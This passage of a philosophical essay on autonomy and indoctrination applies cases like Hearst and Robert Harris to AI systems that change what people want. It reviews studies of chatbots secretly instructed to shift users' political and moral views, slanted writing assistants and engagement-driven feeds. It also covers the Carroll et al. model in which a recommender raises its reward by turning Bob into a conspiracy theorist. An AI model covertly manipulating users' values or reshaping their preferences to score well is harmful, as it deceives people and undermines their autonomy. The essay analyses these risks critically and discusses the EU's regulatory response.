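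Morse's central objection concerns agency. He held that every environment makes some choices easy and others hard, but that deprivation rarely removes the power to choose. He also thought that excusing people who freely break the law treats them as less than autonomous, a concern similar to Narayan's worry about treating women as dupes. But Morse's point about hard choices also applies to many indoctrinated adults, so it doesn't distinguish Hearst's case from Murdock's.

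Robinson comes closer to separating them. He thinks a deprived background is unlikely to support a defence by itself, but might if it forced on someone beliefs and values that drove him towards the crime and that he could not reasonably have been expected to resist. By that standard, a harsh enough childhood and a harsh enough captivity would count equally, but most childhoods in poor neighbourhoods would not count.

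*Should American Criminal Law Recognize Coercive Indoctrination as a Mitigating Factor?* (2026) argues that indoctrinated offenders deserve less blame but rarely a full excuse, because their new beliefs typically compete with what they already knew about right and wrong. If so, someone like Wolf's JoJo, whose bad childhood never taught him better, has a stronger excuse than an adult convert. Ines's earlier knowledge makes her alteration look like an intrusion, but it would also give her less of an excuse for doing wrong.

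### Robert Harris, hindsight and selection

Gary Watson's 1987 essay *Responsibility and the Limits of Evil* uses the example of Robert Harris, whose childhood makes many readers ambivalent about blaming him. In 1978 Harris and his brother stole a car from two teenage boys in California. Harris killed both boys and then ate what was left of their hamburgers. As a child he had longed for his mother's affection, but both parents were violent towards him. He came out of youth detention hardened and began killing animals.

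On Watson's reading, Harris knew what morality demanded and rejected it, but his history still complicates blame. It makes us sympathize with the boy, which is hard to combine with outrage at the man. It also suggests that we might have become as cruel if we had grown up as he did. Neither point excuses him, since a person can be unlucky in his character and still act on it knowingly.

Watson chose Harris because of what he did, and this limits what we can infer about childhoods like his. Harris's sister said that most of the children in the family went on to lead useful lives. She thought Robert had been too young and had suffered for too long to recover. She may be right, but nobody would have looked for an explanation in his childhood if he had led a useful life too. Cult histories have a similar bias, because the groups that attract the most attention are those that end in death or in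 court, and the histories rarely include people who lost interest after two meetings.

Knowing the outcome of a case also affects how we interpret earlier events. After the deaths at Heaven's Gate, the notebook looks like part of a process that destroyed people's judgment, though before them it might have looked like the rule book of an unusually strict monastery. The psychiatrist who called one man's wish authentic did so without knowing the outcome. He may have missed the impairment that Metz sees, or Metz may be inferring it partly from what happened later.

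Asking the people involved doesn't remove the problem. While she was on the run, Hearst dismissed the idea that anyone had brainwashed her, but at her trial she said she had acted out of fear. She had reasons to say each at the time. Former cult members may understand their past better than they did at the time, or they may be describing it in terms they learned after leaving. If Vera left her husband at fifty and said her parents had brainwashed her, we would have the same difficulty telling whether she had discovered something about her upbringing or only come to regret it.

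## AI systems that change what people want

An AI system can influence someone much as a manipulator does. It can pursue a definite goal, such as changing her mind about a tax or keeping her on a website, and adjust to how she responds. But it may also influence millions of people every day for years and leave them with values that nobody chose for them. In that respect it is more like Vera's town than Ines's manipulator.

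Three hypothetical systems combine these features differently. Each leaves a woman preferring, as Ines and Vera do, to put her husband's wishes first.

- A company runs a chatbot that gives marriage advice and has secretly instructed it to make wives more deferential. A married woman talks to it for a month and changes her mind.
- A video app shows people whatever will keep them watching. One viewer lingers over a video of a contented, obedient wife, so the app shows her hundreds more, and she comes to want that life.
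- From the age of four, a girl asks an AI assistant for stories, homework help and advice. By default, the wives in its stories defer to their husbands, and its advice assumes that they should.

| | Would she have resisted? | Were her capacities bypassed? | Did anyone plan the preference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage chatbot | Probably, had she known of the instruction | Not if good arguments convinced her | Yes |
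| Video app | Unclear, since she knows roughly how it works | Partly | No |
| Childhood assistant | She had no earlier values to judge by | She had few at first, and more later | Only if the company chose those defaults |

The tests give the most conflicting results for the marriage chatbot. Its user would object to the secret instruction, but her own judgment may still have helped to change her mind. A theory about planners implies that nothing is wrong with the video app, because the company wanted its user's attention and didn't care what she thought about marriage. Klenk's definition of manipulation fits the app better, since it covers people who are careless about whether their methods reveal reasons. The case of the girl with the assistant raises the same difficulties as Vera's.

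### Chatbots that argue for a position

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 76,977 British adults who rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after talking to a chatbot. The researchers instructed 19 language models to persuade people, covering 707 issues in all. One version of GPT-4o moved opinions by almost 12 points compared with a control group. Conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

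Giving the models personal information about the participants added only 0.43 points on average. This is some evidence against the common fear that AI persuades people mainly by exploiting what it knows about them. But any conversation is somewhat tailored, because each reply responds to what the person just wrote.

The most effective instruction was to provide facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. This seems to lessen the concern that the models bypass people's judgment, since people who change their minds because of evidence are using it. However, the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A woman who reasons carefully from false claims about happy marriages is still misled, even though she has used her own judgment.

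The amount of information may also matter. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with people in 18,978 conversations. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters did, including four world champions. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching.

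This result has two explanations with different implications for autonomy. People may have been more persuaded because they received more good reasons, or because they received more claims than they could check. In the second case, the AI would have overloaded their judgment without quite bypassing it. We can't tell from the experiment which happened.

The hypothetical marriage chatbot also hides its aim, as did the chatbot in an experiment reported in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong used a nine-point scale to rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their ratings. For another four, they had a conversation about something other than morality.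 When the chatbot argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and when it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0. Ratings of the four acts they didn't discuss hardly changed.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this experiment. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme answers tend to drift anyway when people answer the same question twice. The comparison ratings started near the middle, so they wouldn't reveal such a drift, although Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled it out. They also infer that participants were unaware of the influence because participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing, but people can notice that a chatbot is arguing for something and still like it.

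### Writing assistants with a slant

Experiments with writing assistants give better evidence of unnoticed influence. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that favoured one side, and their posts and later survey answers moved towards that side.

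A larger follow-up, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, had 2,582 participants in two experiments. According to Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, participants wrote short essays while the assistant offered slanted phrases that they could accept or ignore. Their opinions moved by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, more than those of a group that read the same arguments as a list before writing. Even the participants who accepted none of the suggestions, about 30 per cent, changed their views.

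Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of participants given the AI assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". In the second experiment, the researchers warned some participants beforehand that the assistant was biased and told others immediately afterwards. Neither reduced the assistant's effect on their views.

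The warnings failed, which complicates Christman's test because even a failed attempt at resistance counts against autonomy. If a participant took the warning seriously and tried to discount the suggestions, the change in her opinion would not be autonomous. If another participant ignored the same warning and changed her mind just as much, the test would treat her differently, although the assistant affected both equally.

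Whether the assistant bypassed anyone's capacities depends on why it worked, which the researchers don't know. Dolan quotes one of them, Sterling Williams-Ceci, on three possible explanations. People may have adjusted their opinions to match what they had written, or inferred from their own essays what they must believe. Either way, they weren't weighing arguments. Or the suggestions may have made one side's arguments easier to think of, so that people weighed a lopsided set of arguments. Upbringing often influences people in this third way too. Vera could always think of reasons for a wife to defer because she had heard so many.

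### Feeds that hold attention

A system designed only to hold attention, like the video app, can favour some content even without being designed to promote an opinion. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a feed that showed the newest posts first. The posts the algorithm selected expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards political opponents (by 0.24). They also made readers feel angrier.

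Anger is a mood, and it may pass without changing what anyone values. The best-known early experiment, which Facebook researchers published in 2014, was also about mood. The researchers changed the number of cheerful and gloomy posts in almost 700,000 people's feeds, and the emotional tone of those people's own posts changed very slightly.

More recent experiments have measured political views. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed moved views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that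 Republicans consider important. Their party loyalties and feelings about the other party did not change significantly.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were already using it. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the algorithm leads people to follow conservative activists, whom they keep following after it is switched off. This is hard to classify as bypassing, because users decided whom to follow and could have stopped at any time. But the algorithm had selected the accounts they chose from, and their choices prolonged its influence after they stopped using it. Socialization often works similarly. A girl whose parents send her to a church youth group makes her own friends there, and ten years later those friends help sustain her views.

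Outsiders also can't easily tell whether anyone planned the political effect. Elon Musk owned X at the time, but an earlier study that Gauthier and colleagues cite found that the algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before he bought the company. The bias towards right-wing content could be a by-product of selecting what people engage with. If planning matters to autonomy, a user can't tell how autonomous her new opinions are without finding out what the company's managers intended.

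In one large experiment, the feeds' designers did plan the effect. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 American election. Five alternative rankings promoted content such as news or posts likely to interest both Democrats and Republicans. Together, the rankings reduced hostility between the parties by about 0.03 standard deviations, or 1.5 degrees on a 100-point scale of warmth towards each side. They had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

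Unlike most social media users, the participants had agreed to take part. But suppose a company adopted one of these rankings without telling anyone. A theory that objects only to planned influence would object to this feed but not to one that made people angrier by accident. If that seems wrong, we are probably judging the feeds by their results rather than by whether someone intended them.

Both experiments found small effects. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports three experiments on YouTube recommendations that also found little short-term change. As with Dhar and colleagues' classes in Haryana, these small effects don't show that the overall influence is small, because nearly all the participants had already used such platforms for years.

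### An assistant used from childhood

General-purpose chatbots have been widely available only since late 2022, so nobody has grown up with one. The evidence about how using one from childhood affects people is therefore indirect.

Gârbacea explains in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) that companies typically train models on the averaged judgments of a few thousand people, most of them English-speaking, Western and educated, and then release the models to billions. If someone asks a model what a wedding looks like, it tends to describe a Western one. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) found that such defaults also affect how people write. A default like this can arise without anyone choosing it, as the expectations of wives did in Vera's town.

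Defaults can also affect which values people have in mind when they make a judgment. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), 200 American adults gave advice on real people's dilemmas. Some first talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, and others read a fixed list of considerations produced by the same models. The researchers told the chatbots to support people's reasoning without recommending anything, and their instructions named no values. People who talked to a chatbot still gave more weight to personal interests such as success, and less to obligations towards others, than those who read the list. The difference was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, and all three chatbots shifted people in much the same direction.

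That is roughly the opposite of what Vera's upbringing did. A girl in her town who used such an assistant might become less deferential, because it would give her a view of marriage she rarely heard elsewhere. Cable television may have had this effect in Indian villages. But if children everywhere use the same few assistants, the assistants' shared defaults could eventually make other views harder to find, perhaps by her granddaughter's generation.

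*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary use by having software classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They looked for conversations in which people handed their moral judgments over to the AI, for instance by saying they trusted only its ethical guidance. Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations were severe cases. The risk of distorting people's beliefs, value judgments or actions was highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8 per cent of which showed at least a moderate risk.

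Sharma and colleagues found no conversation in which the AI had clearly distorted someone's value judgments. But they could detect this only if the person gave some sign of it, such as expressing regret, and they warn that many people would never come back to do so. Someone like Ines would have no regret to express even if she came back, because she approves of her new preference. This method is therefore less likely to detect a change when the system has changed someone's values more completely.

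People also tended to rate the risky conversations more highly than others. A company that trained its assistant to win users' approval could therefore encourage such conversations without meaning to. For a child, the main danger might be to the skills Meyers describes. A girl who asks an assistant whenever she wonders if she was unfair to her brother, and always accepts the answer, gets little practice in working it out herself, even if every answer is right.

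### Opinions, moods and lasting values

*Constructive Alignment* distinguishes four layers of preference: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that are part of a person's identity, and abstract values such as security or kindness. Vera's deference belongs mainly to the third layer, since being a good wife is part of her identity. Most experiments on AI have measured opinions about particular issues, which don't fit neatly into any of the four.

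| Study | What changed | When researchers last measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | Opinions on British political issues | After one month, when 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained |
| Teng and colleagues | Judgments of particular wrongs | After about two weeks, when the change remained |
| *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* | Opinions on social issues | Soon after the writing task |
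| Gauthier and colleagues | Views on policy and current events | After seven weeks on the assigned feed |
| Stray and colleagues | Feelings about the other party | After several months, with the altered feeds still running |
| Rahman and colleagues | Which values people gave priority to | In the next task, when the change had gone |

Despite its title, the experiment by Teng and colleagues measured how people judged a few specific acts. Someone who thinks of an excuse for a manager who promotes his nephew can become more lenient about him while caring about fairness as much as before. Only Rahman and colleagues used a standard questionnaire about values, and the effect they found had disappeared by the time participants considered another dilemma. They interpret it as a change in which values were active at that moment, not a lasting change in what people care about.

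AI can also change behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues found that their AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children. But someone who already cared about hungry children can give more because she has just learned something about them, so the donations don't by themselves show that the AI changed what people want.

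None of these studies has shown that an AI system produced a lasting change in someone's basic values, or ruled out that one could. A University of St.Gallen summary of the experiment on X suggests that political identities may take much longer than a few weeks to change. Repeated temporary shifts might fade each time, or they might build up as people act on them, choose friends and develop habits. To find out, researchers would need to follow the same people for years and compare them with similar people who used the systems less or not at all.

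### When an action changes the preferences that judge it

A company that wanted to avoid all of this and build a system that simply gave people what they want would still have to decide whether to count their earlier or later wants if the system changed them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) states this problem mathematically.

In the usual model, a system chooses actions to maximize its total reward, and a fixed reward function, R, scores how good each step is. Carroll and colleagues let R depend on θ, a person's current state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can change both the world and θ, so the same person can give the same step different scores, R<sub>θ</sub>, at different times.

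In their example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first, Bob doesn't want to see them and scores each day of them at −100. But a single day turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each day of them at +100. For simplicity, suppose a day without them scores 0 either way. The system runs for n days and can show him conspiracy theories every day or never.

| Whose preferences do the scoring | Never | Every day | Every day, if n = 4 |
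|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | 0 | −100n | −400 |
| Bob's after the change | 0 | +100n | +400 |
| Bob's on each day | 0 | 100(n − 2) | +200 |

Never showing Bob conspiracy theories is best according to his earlier preferences, but showing them every day is best according to his later ones. An apparent compromise is to score each day by his preferences on that day. Under this scoring, changing Bob's preferences lowers the score by 100 on the first day and raises it by 100 on every day after that, so the total is higher from the third day on. Carroll and colleagues argue that a recommendation system that maximizes clicks over a long period works roughly like this, because each click reflects what the user wants at the time.

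The numbers in Bob's case would also fit a man who hates exercise until he tries it once and then loves it. We might be glad that someone had changed him, even though it seems obvious that Bob's earlier preferences should take priority. Carroll and colleagues make the same point, that retelling the story can make the influence seem welcome although the mathematics is unchanged. The numbers show only what Bob prefers at each time, not whether he considered the evidence or whether conspiracy theories are worth believing. The first of these matters in historical theories of autonomy, and things like the second matter in some substantive theories.

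Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing among a person's preferences and find that each either permits objectionable influence or is too cautious to be much use. Three of the rules closely resemble ideas about Ines and Vera.

A system could always use the person's original preferences, which would protect Ines. But an assistant that had learned Vera's preferences when she was twenty would try to keep her deferential, and would steer her back if she began to have doubts at forty. The rule also doesn't prevent a system from changing people. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate it once he became one. A system that served his original ambition would push him into a life he would want to leave.

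A system could instead use the preferences the person would have had without it. This is easy for Ines, since we know what she wanted the evening before the alteration. It is harder for a girl who has used an assistant since she was four. Without it, her parents, school and neighbours would have had more influence on her, and their influence might have been worse. This rule treats whatever would have happened anyway as the standard, so we cannot use it to judge whether an ordinary upbringing is a good one.

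The most cautious rule lets a system act only if the person would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing under every set of preferences they could come to have. Under this rule, the system could not act in Bob's case. It also could not have helped the exercise enthusiast take up exercise.

*Constructive Alignment* proposes regulating how preferences change over time and requires, among other things, that people endorse the changes on reflection. But Bob the conspiracy theorist may well endorse what happened to him, as Ines endorses what happened to her, so this requirement faces Benson's objection to Christman. Carroll and colleagues remain fairly hopeful despite these difficulties, because people manage, without a theory, to help friends and relatives whose preferences are changing.

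### The European ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems, and the ban has applied since February 2025. A system is prohibited if it meets all of the following conditions:

1. It uses subliminal techniques, or techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
2. Its aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
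3. As a result, they take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate provision bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. It too applies only if the system materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

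An effect on behaviour is enough to meet the law's second condition, even if nobody intended it. This condition resembles a test of bypassing, because it concerns people's ability to decide. The word "purposefully" in the first condition seems to require an intention, but according to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without its makers intending this. The fourth condition, harm, has no counterpart in most theories of autonomy. Someone who secretly replaced Ines's values with ones that made her richer and happier would still have interfered with her autonomy.

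The ban could cover the marriage chatbot. Its maker deceives users about its purpose, and a woman who gave up her job on its advice might suffer serious financial harm. She would still have to show that the chatbot had impaired her ability to decide and that she would otherwise have kept the job. If it changed only her views on marriage, there might be no decision or harm to which the ban could apply.

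The video app is harder to fit under the ban. Choosing videos by how long people watch is not in itself subliminal or deceptive, and it is difficult to trace a change in someone's wants over several years to any one technique or decision. The provision on age is the one most likely to cover the childhood assistant. But telling a girl stories about obedient wives would count only if it exploited her age, distorted her behaviour and was likely to harm her significantly. Most diffuse shaping of preferences therefore seems to fall outside the ban, whether or not it reduces autonomy.

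A much broader ban would be hard to write, because it could also cover educational software and children's stories, which are supposed to influence children's values. For feeds, the EU's Digital Services Act instead requires very large platforms to offer at least one version that doesn't rely on profiling. This gives a new user a real choice, but it may do little for someone who has used the personalized feed for years. In the experiment on X, people who switched to the chronological feed kept their existing political views.
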